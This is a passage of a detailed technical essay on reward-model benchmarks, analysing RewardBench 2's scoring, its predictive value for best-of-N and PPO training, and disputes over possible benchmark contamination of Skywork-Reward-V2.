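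The **ties** domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one and give the correct answers similar scores. No earlier benchmark in this line tested this, and pairwise accuracy cannot measure it because it ignores how far apart the scores are.

Malik and colleagues define the ties score as a weighted combination of two tests. In the first, all correct answers must score higher than all incorrect ones. In the second, the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the margin between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. If c stands for the correct answers and w for the wrong ones, and the first margin runs from the lowest correct score to the highest wrong one, the two conditions are

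$$\min_c r(c) > \max_w r(w)$$

$$\min_c r(c) - \max_w r(w) > \max_c r(c) - \min_c r(c)$$

The table applies them to the rainbow question, with invented scores from three imaginary reward models.

| Answer | Correct | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Orange | Yes | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Yellow | Yes | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Green | Yes | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
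| Blue | Yes | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Indigo | Yes | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Violet | Yes | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Pink | No | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Brown | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Lowest correct minus highest wrong** | | 1.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| **Highest correct minus lowest correct** | | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Model A passes both tests. Model B ranks every correct colour above pink, so it passes the first, but it fails the second because 0.5 is less than 2.0. Model C fails both because it ranks pink above indigo. Any model that passes the second test also passes the first, since the spread among correct answers can't be negative. The paper does not state the weights, so we can't work out from the definition alone how much credit Model B gets.

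Model B's fault would matter in RLHF. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its scores imply that people would prefer red to indigo 88% of the time but indigo to pink only 62% of the time. A policy model trained on these scores would gain four times as much reward from switching from indigo to red as from switching from pink to indigo, so it would learn to repeat one answer. Model A's scores imply probabilities of 69% and 85% for the same two comparisons.

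The second test compares two margins from the same reward model, so multiplying all of that model's scores by ten would not change the result. This makes the measure fair across reward models with very different score ranges.

Random guessing scores close to zero in this domain. With seven correct and two wrong answers, it has a 1 in 36 chance of ranking all the correct ones above the wrong ones, and longer lists lower the odds further. The 25% baseline therefore applies only to the other five domains, and a model that scored every answer at random would get close to 21% overall.

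### From six domains to one number

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Precise instruction following, math and ties together contain 445 items, less than a quarter of the benchmark, but make up half the score. One ties item is worth up to 0.16 points of the overall score, about five times as much as a Focus item.

This weighting gives small domains a lot of influence over the ranking. At 40% accuracy, the standard error for precise instruction following is almost 4 points. The standard error for the total score can reach about 1.4 points, compared with roughly 0.5 for a model near the top of the first RewardBench. RewardBench 2 leaves far more room for improvement, but a lead of a point or two is even less reliable than it was on the first benchmark.

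Generative judges do not output a reward, so Malik and colleagues tried two other ways of scoring them. In the ranking version, the judge is given all four answers at once and picks the best. In the rating version, it scores each answer separately from 1 to 10. If the correct answer ties for first place, the judge earns one point divided by the number of tied answers. The paper reports whichever version gave the higher result, which slightly favors judges over scalar models. However, some companies' content filters may have lowered their judges' scores by blocking requests in the safety domain.

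A judge that sees all the answers together could also get a safety item right just by picking the answer that differs from the others, since one answer does not comply and the other three do. A scalar model can't do this because it scores each answer separately.

Judges have to rate the answers in the ties domain because, as Ai2 explains in its instructions for running the benchmark, an item can have 20 or more answers, too many to rank at once. Judges tend to give several answers the same rating, which loses them points in the other domains but can help them in ties. For example, a judge that gives all seven colours a 9 and pink a 3 passes both tests easily.

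Several later papers have changed these rules, so a "RewardBench 2 score" can mean different things. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset, which does not suit its setup of picking one answer from four. Of the remaining 1,763 items, it uses 500 to develop its method and 1,263 to test it. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also drops the Ties subset, and it counts an item as wrong whenever the correct answer shares the top rating. If a judge gave the correct answer and one wrong answer the same top rating on 20% of the items, that rule would put its accuracy 10 points below what Malik and colleagues' rule would give.

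*Open Rubric System* (2026) splits each item into pairs instead. Its judge compares the correct answer with each wrong one in both orders, and the item counts as a win only if the correct answer beats all the others. With three wrong answers, a judge guessing at random would have to guess correctly six times, a chance of one in 64 instead of one in four. None of these choices is unreasonable, but scores obtained under different rules should not be ranked together.

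### Answers from twenty models

Apart from the ties items, the answers come from 20 language models, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other researchers had already shown that generative judges favour their own text. Malik and colleagues used such a varied set mainly because a reward model might likewise favour text from the language model it was built on, a bias they measured themselves.

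Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer each of 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen then scored the answers. Because each reward model has its own scale, the researchers converted the scores into ranks from first to eighth and averaged these over all prompts. The eight language models were not equally good, but all the reward models ranked the same answers. So if Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's answers higher than the other reward models do, the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference.

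Each group ranked answers from its own family higher than the other groups ranked them. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it persisted when Malik and colleagues compared reward models trained on the same data. The training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's answers more than models trained on Skywork's data did.

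A benchmark with answers from a single model could therefore help or hurt every reward model built on that model, depending on whether that model's text appears more often among the correct or the wrong answers. Mixing sources spreads this effect out but does not remove it. Llama 3.1 and the Tulu 3 models built on it account for four of the nine models in factuality and four of the eight in Focus, so the pool still leans towards one model family.

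Using answers from a variety of models may also have partly restored an old shortcut, in which a reward model succeeds by recognising the stronger writer. RM-Bench took both answers in most pairs from GPT-4o to prevent this. In RewardBench 2's factuality items, answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model can appear side by side, and the accurate answer will more often come from the stronger model. The released data name the model behind each answer, so researchers could test for the shortcut by checking whether scores fall on items where the correct answer comes from a weaker model.

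### The five designs compared

The next table compares RewardBench 2 with the four benchmarks that came before it. PPE has two rows because its votes and checkable answers work so differently.

| Benchmark | Size | Prompts | Answers compared | Writers of the answers | Basis of the labels | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Existing tests and datasets | 2 | Strong and weak models, some people | Known errors or a stronger writer, with human checks | 50% |
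| RM-Bench | About 1,300 prompts, nine comparisons each | Existing tests | 2 | Mostly GPT-4o | Human checks, unit tests, known results | 50% |
| RMB | 17,131 pairs and 3,786 lists | Real users, mostly public WildChat | 2, or 3 and more | 14 models | Scores from GPT-4 | 50% for pairs, at most 33% for lists |
| PPE, votes | 16,038 pairs | Real users of Chatbot Arena | 2 | 20 models | One user's vote | 50% |
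| PPE, checkable answers | 2,555 prompts | Existing tests | Up to 32 | Four models, one per prompt | Programs | Depends on the prompt |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 items | 70% unreleased WildChat | 4, more for ties | 20 models | AI judges, programs or people, depending on domain | 25%, near zero for ties |

Malik and colleagues' own comparison lists RewardBench 2 as the only one of these benchmarks to combine real users' prompts, unseen prompts, lists of more than two answers and several skills. That is fair, except that three in ten of its prompts do not come from unreleased conversations. PPE's votes also had human, unseen prompts, but they measure only which answer a user liked better. RMB had users' prompts and lists of answers, but its prompts were already public.

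They also distinguish benchmarks that measure accuracy from those that measure agreement with someone's preferences. They put RewardBench 2 in the first group and RMB in the second, because GPT-4 chose the better answer in RMB. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because language models also produced the labels for factuality and safety, which make up half of RewardBench 2's items. But whether an answer contains a false statement or complies with a harmful request has a more definite answer than which of two replies is better, so a second judge or a person can check those labels.

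## June 2025: what RewardBench 2 showed about the older scores

The best score on RewardBench 2 at launch was 77.2%, which newer models beat within weeks. The table shows ten of the leading models and leaves out any added to the leaderboard later. The scores come from Malik and colleagues and from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which also lists totals on the first RewardBench.

| Model | Old total | New total | Precise instruction following | Math | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety |
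|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview (judge) | – | 77.2 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 65.7 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | – | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 |
| Ai2's own 70B model | – | 76.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 88.4 |
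| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 75.8 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 73.7 | 82.6 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | – | 75.4 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 92.1 | 90.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 76.7 | 81.8 | 91.7 | 96.9 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 92.9 | 73.9 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 68.8 | 76.5 | 97.6 | 91.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 73.1 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 93.3 |

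The six models with a total score on the original RewardBench scored between 17.7 and 19.4 points lower on RewardBench 2, slightly less than the drop of 20 or more points that Malik and colleagues report for leading models. Weaker models lost more. Across the 24 outside reward models that *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists with scores on both benchmarks, the average loss was 24 points, and a small InternLM2 model lost 43. The gap between the best and worst of these 24 grew from 14 points on RewardBench to almost 38 on RewardBench 2.

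That improves resolution, but it does little to help rank the top models. INF-ORM's total has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a lead over a similar model has to exceed roughly 3 points to be significant, but the top eight models are within 2 points of each other.

The room for improvement is also concentrated in a few domains. INF-ORM fell 23.5 points short of a perfect total. It lost 9.7 of those points on precise instruction following, which has 160 items, and another 9.3 on math and factuality. It lost only 2.2 on Safety and Focus, which together contain just over half of the benchmark's items and were already close to saturation at release.

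### How much of the drop is format

Part of the drop comes from the format alone, since a four-answer item requires three wins at once. Let P be a reward model's accuracy on four-answer items and p the share of single comparisons it wins. Every failed item contains at least one lost comparison and at most three, which gives

$$P \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1-P}{3}$$

INF-ORM's 69.9% in math therefore corresponds to a pairwise accuracy between 69.9% and 90.0%. If its errors were independent, P would equal p³, so p would be about 89%.

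Independence is not quite right, because all three comparisons involve the same correct answer. The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to four answers. If the three wrong answers are equally tempting, it gives

$$p = \frac{3P}{1+2P}$$

This formula correctly converts a guesser's 25% into 50%, whereas the cube root would give 63%. The table applies each method to INF-ORM.

| Domain | Four-answer accuracy (lowest possible p) | Bradley-Terry | Independent errors | Highest possible p |
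|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.1 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 91.4 |
| Precise instruction following | 41.9 | 68.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |
| Math | 69.9 | 87.4 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| Safety | 96.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Focus | 90.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| **Average** | **74.5** | **88.1** | **89.9** | **91.5** |

Without the Ties subset, INF-ORM's score fell 20.6 points, from 95.1 on RewardBench to 74.5 on RewardBench 2. The change in format can explain at most 17 of those points, so the change in content must explain at least 3.6. The Bradley-Terry estimate is about 14 points from format and 7 from content.

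Even that estimate probably overstates the format's effect, because the formula treats all items in a domain as equally hard. Suppose a model always passes half of the items and guesses on the rest. It will pass 62.5% of all items and win 75% of its comparisons, but the formula would give a win rate of 83%. A fair guess is that the format accounts for about two thirds of the drop, or less.

The average also combines changes in opposite directions. INF-ORM's new safety score is higher than the 93.6 that INF reported for the old section, despite the stricter format, so the new safety comparisons must be easier for this model. Focus also looks easier than Chat Hard, at about 96% per comparison against 91%. Math is clearly harder. The old Reasoning score of 99.1 implies at least 98% on the mathematics pairs, where the answer format gave away the correct choice, while the new math figure cannot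 exceed 90%.

The original RewardBench has no counterpart to RewardBench 2's precise instruction following category. In that category, INF-ORM picks the better response in at most 81% of pairwise comparisons, and more plausibly about 70%, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) scores each RewardBench 2 item as three separate comparisons and reports the share that a judge gets right. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow different users' preferences, measures both pairwise and best-of-N accuracy. If more benchmarks reported both, readers would not have to estimate pairwise accuracy from best-of-N scores, or the reverse.

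### Did developers tune to the old benchmark?

Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models. Across 17 of them, scores on the two versions of RewardBench had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was weaker for models from other developers, which Malik and colleagues read as a sign of possible "metric capture", meaning that those developers had tuned their models to the first version.

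But a correlation depends heavily on how widely the scores are spread. The 17 models range from 6.1% to 72.9% on RewardBench 2 because Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three of them on flipped preferences. Those three scored 42.0%, 21.9% and 6.1%, and they account for about three quarters of the variance. Almost any two sensible tests would both give them low scores, which raises the correlation between the tests. Across the same 17 models, the old benchmark correlates at 0.98 with RM-Bench and at 0.94 with PPE's votes, slightly higher than RewardBench 2 does.

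For the 24 outside models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the correlation between old and new scores is 0.87. A fairer comparison uses the typical error in predicting a new score from an old one:

$$\text{scatter} = SD_{\text{new}} \times \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

The scatter is about 4.4 points for the 17 models (18.1 × 0.24) and 5.0 for the outside models (10.3 × 0.49). With the same scatter as the 17, the outside models would have had a correlation of 0.90, so most of the difference between 0.97 and 0.87 comes from the range of scores. Much of the rest comes from the three InternLM2 models, since the correlation rises to 0.93 without them.

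The correlation between old and new scores is even weaker near the ceiling, at 0.55 among the eleven outside models that scored at least 92.5 on the old benchmark. Their old scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.5. Sampling error on the two tests would limit the correlation to roughly 0.7 even if both measured the same ability. Many top models are also similar to each other. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the old top 20 share a base model or very similar training data. The correlations are therefore little evidence for Malik and colleagues' claim about tuning, though it may still be right.

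Average scores are a better test. If the old leaders had only learned the old benchmark, their lead over earlier models should shrink on new prompts. The table compares those eleven leaders with the six outside models that scored below 85 on the old benchmark.

| Benchmark | Six models below 85 | Eleven models at 92.5 or above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 82.6 | 93.7 | 11.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 53.8 | 74.0 | 20.2 |
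| PPE, checkable answers | 57.9 | 61.1 | 3.2 |
| RM-Bench | 68.2 | 70.4 | 2.2 |
| RMB | 65.0 | 65.7 | 0.7 |
| PPE, votes | 61.1 | 60.8 | −0.2 |

The advantage did not shrink on RewardBench 2. It was 20 points, which the four-answer format inflates, but that is still equivalent to about 12 points in pairwise comparisons. Most of the prompts had never been public, so memorisation can't explain much of the advantage, and the earlier climb from the low 80s to the mid-90s must have reflected skills that transfer.

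The older scores transferred to very little else, however. The leaders were no better than the older models at predicting users' votes, and barely better on RMB. One possible reason is that largely the same team built both versions of RewardBench, and both test for similar qualities, such as refusing harmful requests and staying on the subject. If so, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

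Malik and colleagues' training experiments support this explanation. They trained reward models from five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using either Skywork's pairs or the preference data behind Ai2's Tulu 3 models. Liu and colleagues had used RewardBench to compare datasets when they assembled the Skywork pairs. Averaged over the five base models, the reward models trained on Skywork's pairs scored 15 points higher on Focus and 7 points higher on safety than those trained on the Tulu 3 data, but 11 points lower on factuality. Average scores in the other three domains differed by less than 3 points.

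So the data that had done well on the old benchmark helped most in the two domains that closely follow that benchmark and hurt in one new domain, a pattern that reflects specialisation rather than cheating. The factuality result needs some caution, though, because GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs and was also one of the two judges for the factuality items. A reward model trained on its preferences may have had an advantage there.

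### Best-of-N sampling

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models choose among several answers. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt. A Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote the answers, and the prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. The reward models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The factuality domain was the best single predictor, and the math domain predicted results in both mathematics and code especially well.

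The correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-N performance also depends on the range of scores. It is 0.92 across the 17 reward models with published individual results, but 0.66 without the three trained on flipped preferences. That is still a useful signal, though with 14 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9.

The model that wrote the answers also affected the result. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but too many of the 16 answers were correct for choosing among them to show much about the reward model, so they used a weaker one to write the answers. This is a sensible way to test a reward model, but the ranking will probably matter less to a developer whose model is already good at a task.

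### Training with PPO

Malik and colleagues then used the 17 reward models to train the same Tulu 3 model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-N column gives the seven-test average from the sampling experiment.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with Tulu data | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
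| Three built on Tulu, with flipped preferences | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Two built on Tulu, with Skywork data only | 66.7, 65.6 | 50.0, 49.2 | 57.0, 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9, 71.9, 69.4 | 56.4, 55.7, 54.7 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the models trained with them performed almost equally well. The best result came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest of the nine. RewardBench 2 was useful for identifying reward models bad enough to do damage, but not for choosing among the decent ones.

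The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, yet the one that scored 72.9 improved the policy model by less than half a point. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The Llama-based models were also the best at picking among Tulu's answers in best-of-N sampling, so they could evaluate Tulu's writing well. The problem arose only when the policy model was trained on their scores.

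The cause of the gap is less clear, because the experiment used only one policy model and did not include the reverse case, a Llama policy model trained with Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models. Without that test, the gap could still be due to a weakness of these particular reward models in PPO. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the gap remained.

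Ai2 said in its announcement that RewardBench 2 scores were more correlated with results in both RLHF and inference-time use. The PPO results don't support the claim about RLHF. Malik and colleagues write that other benchmarks also predict best-of-N results well and RLHF results poorly.

The training experiment by Frick and colleagues also gives no evidence that RewardBench 2 predicts RLHF results well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports RewardBench 2 scores for six of their nine reward models, and these correlate at −0.51 with the Arena scores of the resulting policy models. InternLM2-7B-Reward has the lowest benchmark score of the six (53.4) but produced the best policy model. Six models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, and the larger Skywork model may not have been running properly, but a benchmark that predicted RLHF well should have correlated better with these results.

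### Choosing a reward model by rank

The ranking is a reasonable place to start when choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling or data filtering. Lambert told VentureBeat that users can pick the best model for their domain and expect related performance. Domain scores are more relevant than the total but noisier, so shortlisting several models and comparing them on one's own prompts makes more sense than taking the top one.

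QRM-Gemma-2-27B shows the risk of using a reward model without testing it first. It ranked second at launch, but in Skywork's tests it agreed with only 52.3% of PPE's user votes, when random guessing would agree with 50%. A faulty setup could explain the low score, but a developer would also want to discover that before using the model.

A high rank is a poor reason to download a particular reward model for RLHF. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the leading model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage. This takes little compute compared with the training it supports. One of their 8-billion-parameter reward models took 64 GPU hours per pass through the data, while a single PPO run took 768 GPU hours (two days on 16 GPUs).

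## July 2025 to December 2026: scores on the successors rise

In early July 2025, about a month after RewardBench 2 came out, Skywork, whose 2024 models had led the first RewardBench, released Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of eight small scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The flagship, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, took the top score on all five benchmarks described so far. It scored 96.0% on RM-Bench, where the previous best was 86%, and 89.3% on RMB, where GPT-4o had led with 73.8%.

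The team also tested its models on JudgeBench, a benchmark for generative judges that Tan and colleagues had published in October 2024. *FastGuide* (2026) describes each item as a pair of answers from the same model, one objectively correct and one plausible but wrong, in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. The main set has 350 pairs.

The scores below come from the team's report, *Skywork-Reward-V2*. INF-ORM was the best open scalar model before the release. The last column combines the votes of the language models that had helped label Skywork's training data.

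| Benchmark | INF-ORM, 70B | V2, Qwen3 8B | V2, Gemma 2 9B | V2, Llama 3.1 8B | V2 flagship, Llama 3.1 8B | Judge ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 93.7 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.8 | – |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 82.6 | 86.1 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 81.2 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| PPE, votes | 64.2 | 70.6 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 75.7 |
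| PPE, checkable answers | 64.4 | 75.1 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 87.8 |

The flagship removed 84% of INF-ORM's shortfall from a perfect score on RM-Bench but only 43% on RewardBench 2. Contamination is least likely on RewardBench 2, because most of its prompts had never been public and the dataset was only weeks old, so the 10-point gain there is good evidence that the model is better. The margin on RM-Bench, which had been public for nine months, is much less reliable evidence.

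On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborately styled, the flagship scored 93.5%, compared with 54.0% for INF-ORM. Accuracy also rose on pairs of equal style, from 80.0% to 96.9%, so the flagship did not simply replace one bias with another. But its average of 96.0% over four domains means it scored at least 84% in code, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored about 73%. It is surprising that a model that processes each program once and outputs a number did so much better.

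### How Skywork built the training data

The V2 models use the standard Bradley-Terry loss, so their advantage must come from the data or the base model. Skywork gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and cleaned them in two stages.

Stage 1 started from the cleaned 80,000-pair dataset of 2024. Language models generated notes on each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Annotators then checked pairs with the help of search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The pairs they checked formed a gold set, and the team trained a reward model on a silver set of pairs labelled by language models.

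The team then tested this reward model on the gold set and searched the pool for pairs similar to those it found difficult. If p is the probability that the model gives to the gold label, the number of similar pairs to fetch is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Eight new pairs were added for each gold pair that the model got wrong, four for each one it got right with a confidence of 0.6, and one for each it got right with a confidence of 0.9. Several language models voted on the labels of the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

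In stage 2, the team filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labeling. It trained a second reward model on gold pairs alone, then kept a pair if the original label agreed with this gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model from stage 1. This left 26 million pairs, which Skywork used for seven of the eight models. For the flagship, it added pairs from the 14 million it had discarded, after swapping their chosen and rejected answers.

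Swapping a discarded pair's label makes sense if the filter discarded the pair because its label was wrong. In a check on random samples, people agreed with 92% of the swapped labels and 86% of the kept ones.

Fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs in total. These were well under 1% of the training data, but the experiments suggest they accounted for much of the improvement in scores. On an early 16-million-pair version of the data, the full method reached an average score of 83 after eight rounds, while filtering with only language models and a reward model levelled off at about 74. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs had almost no effect.

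The team measured such gains by average scores on public reward model benchmarks. After each round, it also checked the current model on an internal set of human-labelled pairs, but it says the pipeline did not depend on those internal scores. The team could still see which choices raised the public scores, and a method can become tuned to a benchmark this way without any test items entering the training data.

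### Wang's objection and the five-letter test

Zhilin Wang, who had recommended RM-Bench only weeks before, responded to the release with *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. He found it implausible that one model should lead by so much everywhere, given that earlier models' scores on PPE's votes and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of just 0.03. The low correlation supports his argument less than it seems to, because most of the earlier leaders shared a base model or training data, and two tests can easily appear unrelated when the models are so similar.

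His other reasons are stronger. JudgeBench consists of problems that suit reasoning models, and this model does no reasoning. Skywork had not released the new preference data, so nobody outside Skywork could search it for test items. The report also included no test of the model in RLHF.

Wang then tested indirectly for overfitting. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge items end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen option five times, as in "KKKKK". The answers already state the letter elsewhere, so a reward model shouldn't need the string. He removed the instruction from the prompts and the string from the answers, then rescored five Skywork models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his percentages.

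| Model | Before | After | Net items lost | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 flagship | 80.5 | 66.9 | 21 | 45% |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 7 | 19% |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 9 | 30% |
| 2024 model, v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 9 | 60% |
| 2024 model, v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 8 or 9 | 65% |

The flagship lost 13.6 points and the others about 5 each. The flagship's drop is too large to be chance, but the 14-item gap between it and the closest of the other models is less certain. That gap is about 2.6 standard errors if removing the string only turned right answers into wrong ones, but about 1.7 if ten items in each model also went from wrong to right. Wang published only totals, so the true figure is unknown.

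Sensitivity to the string does not prove contamination either. Skywork's v0.1 lost the largest share of its above-chance accuracy, even though Skywork released it in September 2024, before JudgeBench was public. A scalar model computes its score at the end of the text, so a string such as "KKKKK" near the end may make the answer easier for the model to detect.

The comparison with the sister model is harder to dismiss. Both models start from Llama 3.1 8B and share 26 million pairs. The flagship's extra data gave it a nine-item lead, which disappeared when the string was removed. The flagship probably learned this template from something in that data, which could have been JudgeBench itself, a reworded copy, or an unrelated dataset with the same instruction. Wang says the model "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark.

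The test covers one subset of one benchmark, so it cannot explain the scores on the other six benchmarks. Losing 21 items would lower the flagship's JudgeBench total by 6 points. That total needs correcting regardless, as Wang also noticed, because Skywork weighted the four categories equally, while JudgeBench weights every item equally. On the official measure, the flagship scores about 82% instead of 83.4%, and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scores 80.9% instead of 86.2%. This puts the flagship narrowly ahead of o3-mini, which had scored higher in Skywork's table.

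### Llama against Qwen

Wang also suspected that the base model had contributed to the contamination, because Llama 3.1 8B did much better than the newer Qwen3 8B after training on the same preference data. He cited gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but those figures compare Qwen with the flagship, which was also trained on the additional swapped pairs. With identical data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points, and the average gap across all seven benchmarks is 6.5 points.

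Llama's large lead over Qwen at 8 billion parameters does not hold at smaller sizes. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 77.1, slightly below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at 77.8. The 8-billion-parameter models improved on those averages by 8.7 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, Llama rose from 67.8% to 86.5%, while Qwen rose from 67.9% to 70.1%.

Exposure of Llama 3.1 to test prompts could produce such a jump, but so could an ordinary difference between base models. The Gemma version's average of 82.8 supports the second explanation, because it is closer to Llama's score than to Qwen's and Google's model has a different training history from Meta's. But larger models also memorise more, so both explanations remain possible.

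In a second comparison, using Gemma, the new data helped much more on RM-Bench than on RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues, in a study of reweighting preference pairs, had trained Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's 2024 data. Their unmodified model scored 66.9% on RM-Bench and 77.4% on RewardBench 2. The same base model trained on the 2025 data scored 86.1% and 78.1%, a gain of 19 points on the older benchmark and less than one on the newer. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different training methods and may have treated the ties domain differently. For Llama 3.1 8B, Skywork reported gains on both benchmarks, from 64.7% to 92.8% on RM-Bench and from 71.8% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2.

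### The later checks and the training results

A revised version of the Skywork report adds material on two of Wang's complaints, though it isn't framed as a reply to him. The first is contamination. The original filter removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. The later check looked for runs of 5 to 13 words in both prompts and answers, and used a language model to separate stock phrases from true copies. It found no further contamination.

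If the check worked as described, this makes large-scale copying of test items unlikely. The check would miss thorough paraphrases and anything Llama itself had learned, and outsiders cannot repeat it without the data.

The revised report lists GPT-OSS-120B among the labelling models used in the final stage, but OpenAI released that model in August 2025, a month after Skywork published the flagship's scores. Some of the description must therefore refer to later work.

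The second addition is an experiment in which the team used four reward models to train two policy models, then tested the trained models on four chat benchmarks. The table gives the average over those benchmarks next to each reward model's own average on the seven reward model tests.

| Reward model | Average on reward model tests | Llama 3.1 8B after training | Qwen2.5 7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
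| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better benchmark scores corresponded to better policy models in both columns, and the best results slightly exceeded the official chat versions' scores (40.2 and 51.2). This is stronger support than Skywork's first generation had. However, the team chose the training prompts from its own data pool, and language models grade the chat benchmarks. The team also used the 26-million-pair version, so the experiment did not test the flagship that Wang had questioned.

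Outside evaluations confirm the models' test scores more than their usefulness in training. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter V2 model in October 2026 and measured 97.6% on RewardBench, 92.3% on RM-Bench and 76.4% on JudgeBench. The first two scores are close to Skywork's figures, and the third is somewhat lower. This kind of check rules out misreporting but not contamination, since a contaminated model would also reproduce its scores.

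Many other papers merely copy the scores, so a number that appears in ten papers may come from a single measurement. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), for example, took the baselines in *Diffusion Reward Models* from an earlier published table where they could.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closest to an outside test of the model in practical use. In *Skill-RM*, they had the weaker Qwen3 8B version pick the best of ten answers written by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their own judge picked better answers on instruction following and on one of two coding tests.

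### Closed test data and other remedies

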